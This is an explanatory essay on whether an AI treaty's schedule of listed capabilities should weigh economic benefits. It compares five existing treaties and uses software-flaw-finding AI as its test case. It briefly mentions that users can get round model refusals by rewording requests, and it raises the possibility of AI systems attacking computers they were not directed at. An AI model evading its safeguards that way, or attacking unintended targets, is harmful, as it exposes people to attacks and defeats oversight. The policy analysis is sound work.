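# Should the economic benefits of general-purpose AI capabilities count when a treaty decides which capabilities to list?

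## What is a treaty listing, and how could economic benefits enter one?

Many treaties name the items they control in a schedule, also called an annex, which member states can revise without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. Treaties on toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs, chemical weapons and trade in endangered species all have such lists. A listing is the decision to add an item to the schedule, which makes the treaty's duties apply to that item.

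An AI treaty could work the same way. Its schedule would list capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do, where a chemicals treaty lists substances. Many of the capabilities that worry governments are general-purpose, with many harmless uses and some harmful ones, so the members would need a rule about usefulness. They could list a capability if it is dangerous, however useful it is, which is hazard-only listing. Or they could list it only if the danger outweighs its benefits. No treaty with a schedule of AI capabilities was known by early December 2026, so the arguments on both sides draw on older treaties, draft AI treaties with other structures, and studies of what AI systems do.

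### The steps of a listing

Listing procedures vary by treaty, but most resemble that of the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants. A member state nominates an item and submits the evidence against it. A committee of experts checks the nomination against the treaty's criteria, gathers more evidence and writes an assessment. Somebody also has to propose a control measure, which is what the listing will require of members, such as notification, a licence, a restriction to certain uses or a ban. At this point the committee may carry out a socio-economic evaluation, an assessment of the costs of controlling the item and the benefits people would lose.

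The committee then makes a recommendation, and the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's member states, usually makes the final decision. Some conferences require consensus, so a single state can prevent, or "block", a listing that the experts have recommended. Others can decide by a large majority if consensus fails. A listing may carry exemptions, which allow continued use of the item for a named purpose, often for a limited time. Later meetings review the exemptions and sometimes the listing itself.

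### Hazard, risk and usefulness

Hazard is the harm a thing can cause, however likely or unlikely that harm is. Drain cleaner can burn a child's throat, so it is equally hazardous on the kitchen floor and in a locked cupboard. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its size, given how people use and guard the thing. Locking the cleaner away lowers the risk, as does having no child in the house. Some AI policy uses a narrower measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond a stated baseline. If every shop on the street sells the same cleaner, one more bottle adds little risk.

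An assessment can move from hazard to risk without weighing benefits. A committee could study how locks and cupboards reduce the risk from drain cleaner without considering what a clear drain is worth. Weighing that benefit is a separate step, and the dispute over listing is about whether to take it.

For AI, a good test case for the two positions is the capability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Any sizeable program contains mistakes that nobody has noticed. A system with this capability reads a program's code or probes a running copy, finds a mistake that would let an outsider take control, and writes code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. An attacker runs the exploit on somebody else's machine, while the software's maker runs it on a test machine to confirm that the flaw is real and then writes a repair. The work is the same until the exploit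 is run, so a test that detects the capability cannot distinguish an attacker's tool from a defender's.

AI models have recently hacked into websites, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. The capability has real benefits too, though they may come late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) allow that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical computer systems against attack, but they expect a window before then in which AI can already carry out attacks and the hardening is unfinished. This is a forecast, and they don't say how long the window would last. If they are right, a committee that simply added up the capability's lifetime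 value to defenders would overlook this window, which is the period that matters most.

### Four places where benefits could enter

Economic benefits could enter most directly through the criterion for listing. If the treaty requires the committee to weigh usefulness against danger, a valuable enough capability stays off the schedule, and members have no obligations regarding it. A state that opposed listing the flaw-finding capability would argue that repairing the flaws it finds prevents more break-ins than attackers cause by using it.

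A treaty can exclude usefulness from its listing criterion and still let members consider it when they choose the control measure. A capability is then listed because it is dangerous, and its value to defenders is a reason to require licences instead of a ban.

Exemptions do the same thing more selectively. In a hypothetical case, the members ban the capability but let national cyber-emergency teams and operating system makers keep it for five years, after which they must reapply.

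Economic benefits can also influence the final vote, even if the treaty doesn't mention them. Delegates to the conference of the parties vote as their governments instruct them, and a government whose companies earn money from a capability can vote against listing it while citing only gaps in the evidence. The drafters of a treaty can require states to give reasons, or lower the majority that a listing needs, but they cannot stop a state from considering its economy. A hazard-only criterion therefore shifts the consideration of benefits to later stages, some of them harder to observe, rather than removing it from the process.

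How much any of this matters depends on what a listing triggers. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI which finds software flaws is worth $20 billion a year to defenders:

| If a listing triggers | Share of the benefit lost (invented) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of each new system | one thousandth | $20 million |
| A licence for each user | one tenth | $2 billion |
| A ban | all of it | $20 billion |

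A control measure prevents an amount of damage, D, each year, but destroys a share, s, of the yearly benefit, B. Leaving aside the cost of running the scheme, a state that weighs costs and benefits will support the measure when D is greater than s × B. For notification, D has to exceed only $20 million, a low threshold for a capability that could help to shut down a hospital's computers. For a ban, it has to exceed $20 billion. Notification also prevents less damage than a ban would, so D shrinks along with s. But when s is close to zero, even a very large B barely affects the result, so a state that weighs benefits will mostly reach the same answer as one that considers only danger, though their answers will diverge as the duties get heavier.

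Real treaties complicate this picture in two ways. Under some schedules, listing something automatically bans it, so if the listing criterion excludes economic benefits, they can count only through exemptions or in the vote. A government may also fear that a listing that requires only notification this year will become a ban in five years, in which case it will oppose the listing as strongly as it would oppose a ban.

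### Why a capability is harder to list than a chemical

A chemical has a formula that will be the same in ten years. A customs laboratory can test a drum of the chemical, and a second laboratory should get the same result. A state can also ban one solvent and still allow another.

A single AI model has many capabilities. A model that finds dangerous flaws in software also writes and corrects ordinary code, and it uses much the same skill for both, since both require noticing where a program goes wrong. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily get round these refusals by rewording their requests. If refusals are unreliable, banning the one capability means in practice banning the model, or its wide release. The benefits at stake are then those of everything the model does, which are worth far more than finding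 flaws alone.

A capability also has no fixed boundary. "Without human help" could mean that nobody intervenes after the first instruction, or that somebody picks the target and checks the result. The software might be an abandoned hobby project or a phone's current operating system. A system might succeed once in a hundred attempts or ninety times, and its success rate can change with the tools and time that testers allow it. The experts would have to settle each of these points before they could say whether a model falls under the entry.

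AI capabilities also change while the committee deliberates. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They add that researchers have no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities.

### Limits on compute in the draft AI treaties

Difficulties like these probably explain why most people who draft AI treaties have instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can count the thousands of expensive chips that large amounts of it require. A 2023 draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would cap it worldwide. A "conditional" AI safety treaty, which researchers proposed in 2025, would use a compute threshold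 to decide which models face audits, and would let the overseers pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed of these. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they want to stop anyone from building it. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Models made before the agreement may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The paper cites estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the upper limit would prohibit training either again from scratch.

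The draft does define artificial superintelligence by capability, as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that a developer who breaks the compute limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Compute is thus a proxy for the capability, but it becomes less reliable over time. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and training for it would no longer be large enough to be monitored. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI methods partly for this reason, and they let the coalition change the thresholds after the agreement is in force.

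The closest thing to a schedule in their draft is a list of approved training methods, rather than a list of dangers. A technical body maintains the list, and training runs above the lower threshold may use only the methods on it. An Executive Council, initially made up of just the United States and China, has the final say and can veto the technical body's recommendations.

This design takes benefits into account. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement gives up some useful capabilities, and they want explicit carve-outs for safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But when the drafters choose the number, they weigh benefits against risks for everything a larger model might have done, without valuing flaw-finding or any other capability separately.

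### The Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit

Governments have recently begun to discuss capabilities themselves. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

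That last phrase is the closest that leaders have come to the idea of a listing. To set a threshold for a capability, somebody must first name the capability and say how to measure it. But crossing the threshold only leads to a meeting, which reduces the capability's value very little. The usefulness of flaw-finding would therefore give states little reason to keep it off such a list, unless they expected the meeting to lead to stricter measures. The signatories left all of this open. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement binds nobody, creates no agency and specifies no technical thresholds.

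At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's announcement in Finnish, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

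Two other texts from 2026 come close to this idea. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a global roadmap with annexes, one of which would contain shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that governments and AI companies pledged in a Paris declaration on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. Both would need an agreed account of which capabilities are dangerous, but neither attaches to those capabilities the kind of duty that a treaty schedule carries.

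The UN and the Barbadian government hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. At its close, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, dpa-AFX reported. He wants them to develop it "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists contents that include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries to put these into practice, but no schedule of capabilities. Gill had told Goldberg before the summit that the approach would not mean uniform global regulation and that different countries would make different choices. He did hope for common terminology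 and comparable evaluations, which any future list of capabilities would need.

The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Gill pointed to three meetings in 2027 where governments could take the proposal further: the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 in Manchester in December.

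## Where do existing treaties put economic and other benefits?

Five existing treaties with schedules cover persistent pollutants, trade in hazardous chemicals, psychotropic drugs, chemical weapons and trade in wildlife. None requires its experts to show that an item's danger exceeds its economic value. But the treaties differ a good deal in where they allow benefits to count, who judges those benefits, and what qualifies as a benefit.

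### The Stockholm Convention: danger first, costs afterwards

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from their source. Members must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce releases of those in Annex C, which form unintentionally in places such as waste incinerators. Article 8 sets out the procedure for adding a chemical. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) reproduces the treaty with amendments up to 2017.

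A member state submits a proposal and the secretariat checks that it is complete. A review committee of government-designated experts then screens the chemical against the criteria in Annex D, none of which concerns the chemical's benefits. The committee looks for a half-life, the time it takes half of the chemical to break down, of more than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment. It also looks for a concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water, for signs that the chemical travels long distances, and for evidence of harm or toxicity. If a chemical doesn't meet the numerical thresholds, the committee can accept other evidence of persistence and accumulation.

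If the chemical passes, the committee prepares a risk profile under Annex E. The profile covers the amount produced, the chemical's uses, the amount released, and the amount that reaches people and wildlife. It includes uses because they help explain exposure. For example, if farmers sprayed a pesticide on a million hectares, the committee would record the spraying as a route into rivers but would not consider the value of the harvest at this stage.

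The committee then decides whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm "such that global action is warranted". If it is, "the proposal shall proceed", even without full scientific certainty. The committee invites socio-economic information only after this decision. Annex F lists what the information should cover, including the cost and feasibility of control measures, the price and availability of alternatives, and the effects of control on health, farming and the wider economy. The committee uses this information to compare possible control measures in a risk management evaluation.

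Because of this order, the experts judge the danger before any trade ministry submits economic figures. The treaty keeps the danger and the economics separate even when governments overrule the experts. A state whose proposal the committee has twice set aside can appeal to the conference of the parties, but the conference must decide the appeal on the screening criteria or the risk profile, depending on the stage, and not on economic value.

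Economic information also has a place in the procedure, however. The committee bases its final recommendation on both the risk profile and the risk management evaluation. The conference then decides "whether to list the chemical, and specify its related control measures", so the economic information is available for both decisions. Article 8 requires the conference to act "in a precautionary manner", which favours listing when the science is uncertain, but it does not forbid a member from concluding that a dangerous chemical is too useful to list.

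Benefits have a more explicit place in the exemptions. Under Article 4, a member can register for a specific exemption, which expires after five years unless the conference extends it for up to five more. The member has to justify its continuing need, and once no member is registered for an exemption, nobody can register for it again. Exemptions can be narrow. For example, members may use decabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant, in aircraft whose makers applied for type approval before December 2018 and received it before December 2022, and in spare parts for those aircraft. They may also use it in some textiles, but not in clothing or toys.

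Annex B also has "acceptable purposes", which don't carry the same automatic expiry. The entry for PFOS, a fluorinated chemical with many industrial uses, includes both exemptions and acceptable purposes. A later amendment, printed in UK Government (2024), records that exemptions for uses including coatings, rubber and plastics had closed to new registrations. The allowance for economic need can therefore shrink without a new decision on whether the chemical is dangerous.

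Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, three-quarters of those present and voting can list a chemical. A member that cannot accept the listing has a year to opt out. A state can also declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it until it separately ratifies that listing. A government that wants to protect a large industry can therefore continue to allow the chemical even if it loses the vote.

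An AI treaty could copy this sequence fairly easily. Its experts could decide whether the ability to find and exploit software flaws warrants global action, and only then ask defenders what they would lose under each control measure. The criteria are much harder to copy, because capabilities have no measurable property comparable to a chemical's half-life. Exemptions would also be easier to abuse. An inspector can see whether a flame retardant has gone into an aircraft seat or a toy, but a company that holds a model for defensive work can use the same copy for attacks.

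### The Rotterdam Convention: each importer decides

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Listing a chemical in Annex III requires every member to tell the others whether it consents to import the chemical, refuses, or consents under conditions, but it doesn't ban the chemical. Annex II contains the criteria for listing, none of which concerns economic value (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, 2020).

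The process normally starts when countries ban or severely restrict a chemical. Once valid notifications of such actions have come from at least two regions of the world, a review committee examines them. It must confirm that the countries acted to protect health or the environment, and that each based its action on a risk evaluation of its own conditions. It also considers whether the action reduced use and risk, whether the reasons for it apply elsewhere, and whether the chemical is still traded internationally. A notifying country may attach an assessment of socio-economic effects, but none of the committee's criteria cover those effects.

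Economic judgement still matters before and after a chemical is listed. The countries that banned the chemical had presumably decided that they could do without it, so the committee relies on that judgement when it relies on their bans. After the listing, each importing country decides for itself. One that depends on the chemical can keep buying it, while a neighbour with a cheap alternative can refuse. Under the treaty, a country that refuses imports must refuse them from every source and stop making the chemical for its own market, so it can't use a health warning to win customers for a domestic producer.

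A second route covers pesticide formulations that cause severe harm under local conditions of use. A single developing country, or one with an economy in transition, can propose such a formulation without having banned it. The committee then considers whether other countries have a similar climate and use the formulation in similar ways, and whether the precautions depend on equipment or techniques that poorer countries lack. The assessment can therefore reflect how people actually use the product, again without assigning it a monetary value.

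The voting rule makes it hard to list a chemical, even though listing carries such light duties. The review committee can recommend a chemical by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, but the conference of the parties can add it only by consensus (FCDO, 2004). Even an amendment to the main text of the convention can be adopted by a three-quarters vote, though it binds only the states that ratify it. Annex III lists five types of asbestos but omits chrysotile, the most widely used type, because a few states have repeatedly refused to agree.

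The Rotterdam Convention is a useful template for an AI schedule whose only purpose is to warn. If members listed the flaw-finding capability, each government could decide whether to let companies offer it on its territory. But customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals, while users can reach an AI model over the internet. The right to refuse an import would therefore be much less effective unless the exporting state also made its companies block users in the refusing country.

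### Rotterdam's clause on misuse

Annex II ends by instructing the review committee that people's deliberate misuse of a chemical is "not in itself an adequate reason" for listing it, a rule that would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. Annex IV repeats the rule for pesticide formulations. The treaty doesn't explain it, but a likely reason is that almost any pesticide will kill a person who swallows enough of it, so if deliberate poisonings were sufficient, members could list nearly all pesticides. For formulations, Annex IV directs attention to incidents that followed "common or recognized practices", such as a farmer falling ill after spraying a field in the usual way.

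Most of the harm that people fear from flaw-finding AI is intentional misuse, such as an attacker using an exploit to extort money from a hospital. If an AI treaty copied this clause, a committee could not list the capability because of such attacks alone, however many it had documented. It would need another reason, which might be the risk of accidents, such as an exploit escaping from a defender's test machine into a live network. It might also cite the risk of an AI system attacking computers nobody told it to attack, since no human would have intended that misuse. Both are legitimate concerns, but a schedule based on them would leave out intentional misuse, the most obvious reason for wanting control.

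The clause isn't an absolute bar, because "in itself" allows misuse to count alongside another reason, and an instruction to take something into account is weaker than a prohibition. But any government that wanted to protect its AI companies could cite the clause at every meeting, and under a consensus rule it would not have to persuade anyone else that its reading was right.

Under the treaties on drugs and chemical weapons, by contrast, abuse is the main reason for listing a drug, and potential for prohibited use is a main reason for listing a chemical. Drafters who wanted an AI schedule to cover deliberate attacks would do better to borrow listing criteria from those treaties, even if they liked Rotterdam's system of import decisions.

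### The 1971 drugs treaty: doctors assess, governments weigh

The Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers drugs such as LSD and many sedatives and stimulants. Of the five treaties, only this one names economic factors as something to consider in the listing decision itself. Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) sets out the division of labour.

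The World Health Organization (WHO) first examines whether a substance can cause dependence and affect the central nervous system in specified ways, or whether people abuse it with effects like those of a substance already scheduled. It also needs evidence that people abuse the substance, or probably will, on a scale that warrants international control. Its assessment must then cover the likelihood of abuse, the seriousness of the problem and "the degree of usefulness of the substance in medical therapy". The same experts therefore report on both danger and benefit to the deciding body in one document.

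That body is the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations commission of 53 elected member states, which fills the role that a conference of the parties has in other treaties. WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so the Commission cannot replace them with its own. But it also bears in mind "economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors it may consider relevant", and the treaty provides that it "may" add the substance. The Commission can therefore accept all of WHO's findings and still decline to list the substance.

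The Commission also chooses among four schedules. Members must prohibit all use of Schedule I drugs except for scientific work and "very limited medical purposes" in establishments that the government controls or has approved. Drugs in Schedules II to IV remain available for medicine and science under licences and prescriptions. A drug's medical usefulness matters a great deal in this choice, because listing a common sedative in Schedule I would keep it from most patients.

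Other provisions protect legitimate uses. Members may let industry use a listed drug outside Schedule I to make products that aren't psychotropic. They may also exempt a medicine containing a listed drug from many of the controls if its form carries negligible risk of abuse and nobody can recover the drug "by readily applicable means" in a quantity worth abusing. A treaty on AI could include a condition like the second one. A company could then ask for an exemption for a model that has the flaw-finding capability but refuses to use it. An examiner would usually have to reject the request, because users can easily get round such refusals.

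A listing requires the votes of two-thirds of all the Commission's members, or 36 out of 53, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council may confirm, alter or reverse it. A party can also opt out, though only partially, unlike under the Stockholm Convention. It can give notice within 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, but it must explain why and still apply a minimum set, which always includes licences for manufacture, trade and distribution.

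Economic interests probably influenced the system before the Commission made any listing decision. An explanatory note headed *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) describes the treaty's controls as considerably weaker than those of the 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs, and attributes this largely to lobbying by the pharmaceutical industry. The note does not set out its evidence, so it deserves some caution. Still, a debate about listing criteria can miss the influence of industry on treaty negotiations, and an industry that secures light duties at that stage has less to fear from any later listing.

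This division of labour would suit an AI treaty better than the criteria. A technical body could give binding answers on what a system can do, and governments could openly take responsibility for the economic judgement. But WHO assesses usefulness within medicine, where doctors broadly agree on what it means to treat a disease. The flaw-finding capability is useful to banks, phone makers, armies and hobbyists, and no single profession could judge its value to all of them.

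### The Chemical Weapons Convention: peaceful use helps to choose the schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and its three schedules have the narrower purpose of directing inspectors to the relevant factories. The *Annex on Chemicals*, from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A toxic chemical made for hostile purposes counts as a weapon even if it is not listed in any schedule.

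Under the guidelines, members should consider how dangerous a chemical is and how much peaceful use it has. For Schedule 1, they should consider whether it has been used as a weapon or has a high potential for such use, and whether it "has little or no use for purposes not prohibited". The nerve agent sarin is in this schedule. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. It includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. It includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

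Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, duties become lighter as peaceful use increases. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. A phosgene factory above a certain size has to declare its output and may receive inspectors, but it can keep making phosgene. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that helps companies prepare for inspections, also distinguishes the schedules by how much industrial use their chemicals have. The US rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* list "commercial utility" as a basis for the schedules, alongside toxicity and history of use in warfare.

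Benefit here means roughly how many tonnes industry makes for lawful purposes. Measuring benefit this way keeps the assessment simple and hard to manipulate, because nobody has to estimate what phosgene contributes to the world economy. It also means that a dangerous chemical with a large market stays on the schedules, but in one with lighter duties.

Any member state can propose a change to the schedules. The head of the OPCW evaluates its consequences for the treaty, and an Executive Council of 41 states recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects within 90 days, the change takes effect. If a member objects, the conference decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. An adopted change binds every member, including those that objected.

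Members first completed this procedure in 2019. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made their proposal in October 2018, and the OPCW evaluated it that December, according to the decision text reprinted by the Government of Canada (2021). The proposal followed a poisoning in Britain with a nerve agent from a family that was not in the schedules. Russia made a rival proposal. According to CBW Events (2019), which reported from the conference, Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the Council's decisions, which sent both proposals to the full membership. After a year of dispute, the members adopted both by consensus in a few seconds, CBW Events reported. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, called this the first such change in the treaty's history, according to China Daily.

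Agreement took thirteen months, which is quick for diplomacy but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The case is also weak evidence about how members treat economic benefits, because nerve agents of this kind have hardly any civilian market and no industry stood to lose much. Members might have behaved differently over a chemical their factories needed.

Of the five treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention faces the problem most similar to that of general-purpose AI, because the same chemical can serve a legitimate manufacturer or an attacker. Like the convention, an AI treaty could ban attacks with any AI system, whether or not the schedule covered it, and use the schedule only to decide which developers to inspect. Misusing a useful capability would then remain illegal even if the treaty placed only light duties on it.

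But commercial volume would be a poor guide to the right AI schedule. An army needs a large stock of most chemical agents, and inspectors have some chance of noticing its production, whereas an attacker needs only one copy of a model. If members treated the number of users like tonnes, the flaw-finding capability would end up in the lightest schedule as soon as a popular model had it. Companies would also have a reason to release new capabilities quickly and widely, before members could meet to list them.

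### CITES: a valuable species gets no discount

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) dates from 1973. Its Appendix I includes species "threatened with extinction which are or may be affected by trade". Appendix II includes species that could become threatened with extinction unless states regulate trade in them. The conference of the parties has adopted more detailed criteria, covering matters such as a population's size, range and rate of decline. Trade matters in these criteria because it can endanger a species. High demand for an orchid among collectors is therefore a reason for concern, and the income of the people who pick it doesn't count against listing it.

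Countries whose people live off wildlife have tried to change this. In 2004 the conference agreed that members should consider the livelihoods of the poor when they carry out a listing, but this did not change how listings are decided. At the 2022 conference in Panama, a group made up mostly of southern African states proposed adding livelihoods and food security to the listing criteria, but the proposal failed. Its supporters complained that distant governments could vote for a listing whose burden fell on villages near the animals. The same complaint would apply to an AI treaty if states without advanced AI companies, or states with nothing else, could decide what everyone may use.

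Members can add a species to an appendix by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A state that disagrees has 90 days to enter a reservation, which gives it the status of a non-member for trade in that species. An Appendix I listing ends most international trade for commercial purposes. Under Appendix II, trade can continue with an export permit, which the exporting state can issue only if its scientists find that the trade won't harm the species' survival.

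CITES lets members add a species that is in no danger to Appendix II if they need to regulate it in order to control trade in an endangered one. This mostly concerns species that a customs officer can't tell apart. CITES protects what it lists, whereas an AI schedule would protect people from what it lists, but the rule is still relevant because testers have the same difficulty telling attackers' uses of flaw-finding AI from defenders' uses. A similar rule would let members list both. It would also burden legitimate users who had done nothing wrong, and the value of their work would not exempt them.

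### Voting rules and opt-outs compared

The voting rules determine how many states must object on economic grounds to stop a listing. If 100 states vote, one can stop a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, while it takes 26 under the Stockholm Convention and 34 under CITES or in a contested vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 53-member drugs commission, 18 states can stop a listing without voting.

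Treaties that decide listings by majority vote tend to let outvoted states opt out, as Stockholm, CITES and the 1971 drugs treaty all do in some form. Rotterdam binds every member to a listing but requires every member to agree to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the exception because it combines majority voting with no opt-out. States may accept this because the chemicals under its heaviest duties have so little peaceful use, though that is a guess about their motives. If the guess is right, drafters of an AI treaty could not count on states accepting the same terms for a capability that earns a great deal of money.

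Opt-outs would also do more damage in an AI treaty than under CITES, because a state that opted out of a capability's listing could host it for users almost anywhere. A state with a CITES reservation can trade in the species only with buyers in other states that allow it.

| Treaty | Where benefits enter | Who judges them | Vote needed to list | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | After the finding of danger: in the control measure, the exemptions and the final decision | Review committee, then the conference | Consensus, or three-quarters of votes cast; opt-out allowed | Elimination, restriction or reduced releases |
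| Rotterdam Convention | Outside the criteria: in each country's import decision | Importing governments | Consensus only; no opt-out | Each member accepts, refuses or sets conditions on imports |
| 1971 drugs treaty | Medical usefulness in the expert assessment; economic factors in the decision | WHO for medicine, the Commission for economics | Two-thirds of all Commission members; partial opt-out | Licences and prescriptions, or a near-total ban under Schedule I |
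| Chemical Weapons Convention | Extent of peaceful use, in the choice of schedule | Executive Council, and the conference if a state objects | No objection; otherwise consensus or two-thirds of votes cast; no opt-out | Declarations and inspections, with strict production limits under Schedule 1 |
| CITES | Outside the criteria: in how states carry out the listing | Individual governments | Two-thirds of votes cast; reservations allowed | Export permits, or an end to most commercial trade |

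## What is the case for listing on hazard alone?

Under a hazard-only rule, the members of an AI treaty would list the ability to find and exploit software flaws if it was dangerous enough, however much money it saved banks and software makers. Most existing treaties keep economic value out of the experts' criteria, but treaty texts contain few reasons for their rules. The reasons have to come from elsewhere, mainly the philosophy of science, disputes over pesticides, the EU's AI law and the campaign for AI "red lines", which are limits that campaigners want no AI developer or system to cross.

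### Experts judge danger, governments judge sacrifice

One argument for the rule concerns who decides what:

1. Whether a capability is dangerous is largely a question of fact, which experts can answer better than diplomats.
2. How much to give up for safety is a political choice, which governments should make and defend in public.
3. If a single decision settles both questions, outsiders can't tell who decided what.
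4. So the listing should settle only the danger, and governments should weigh the benefits in a separate decision.

Suppose a committee weighs the hazard of flaw-finding AI together with its economic benefits and decides not to list it. A hospital with old computers needs to know why. If the experts found that the systems weren't capable enough to break into anything, the hospital can spend its money elsewhere. If they found that the systems could break in easily but that the software industry's gains outweighed the danger, the hospital needs better defences immediately.

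The first premise is the weak point. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

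Economic benefits can re-enter through the committee's standard of proof. Let p be the committee's estimate of the chance that a capability is as dangerous as people fear, M the damage if the committee misses a real danger, and F the loss from a false alarm. Listing has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the committee should list the capability at anything above a 10% chance. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should list only when the danger is more likely than not. But the loss from a false alarm is mostly the benefit that people give up when members restrict something harmless, so a committee that thinks carefully about its standard of proof will have to consider economic benefits.

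The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide. Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. A treaty's experts do this too, and they tend to have to answer yes or no. The Stockholm committee, for example, has to decide whether a chemical's likely harm warrants global action.

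Judgements of this kind also come up long before the final vote. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) illustrates this with studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers dosed rats with dioxin for two years, and toxicologists examined slides of the rats' livers for signs of cancer. In three sets of evaluations over 12 years, the toxicologists disagreed about some of the slides. Repeating the study with better methods would have cost millions of dollars, so somebody had to decide how to classify the doubtful slides. A wrong classification in either direction had consequences for public health or for industry.

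In *Values in Science*, Douglas proposes a limit on this influence. A value has a direct role when it serves as a reason for a conclusion, and an indirect role when it only helps to settle how much evidence is enough. She allows social and ethical values only the indirect role when scientists interpret evidence. Suppose a system breaks into three of twenty test machines, and a tester restarted it after a crash in one of those three cases. Under Douglas's limit, an expert who worries about missing a real danger may accept this as enough to count as "without human help", but no expert may use the number of people the developer employs as a reason to conclude that the system is incapable.

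But the second expert could instead say that a false alarm would eliminate many jobs, and ask for fifty more tests. Douglas's rule permits this because the economic concern plays an indirect role. Her rule excludes wishful thinking from the evidence but lets economics affect the standard of proof. As a check, she suggests seeing whether an expert's view changes as new evidence arrives. An expert whose view never changes either has very one-sided values or is using them in place of evidence.

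Supporters of hazard-only listing can accept all this and keep most of their argument. Governments could write the standard of proof into the treaty, for instance by requiring a listing whenever the committee puts the chance of a stated harm above 20%. Economic interests would influence that threshold, but governments would set it once, in public, before they knew whose product it would affect. The committee could not then demand stronger evidence for a more profitable capability.

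### Would a benefit test distinguish between capabilities?

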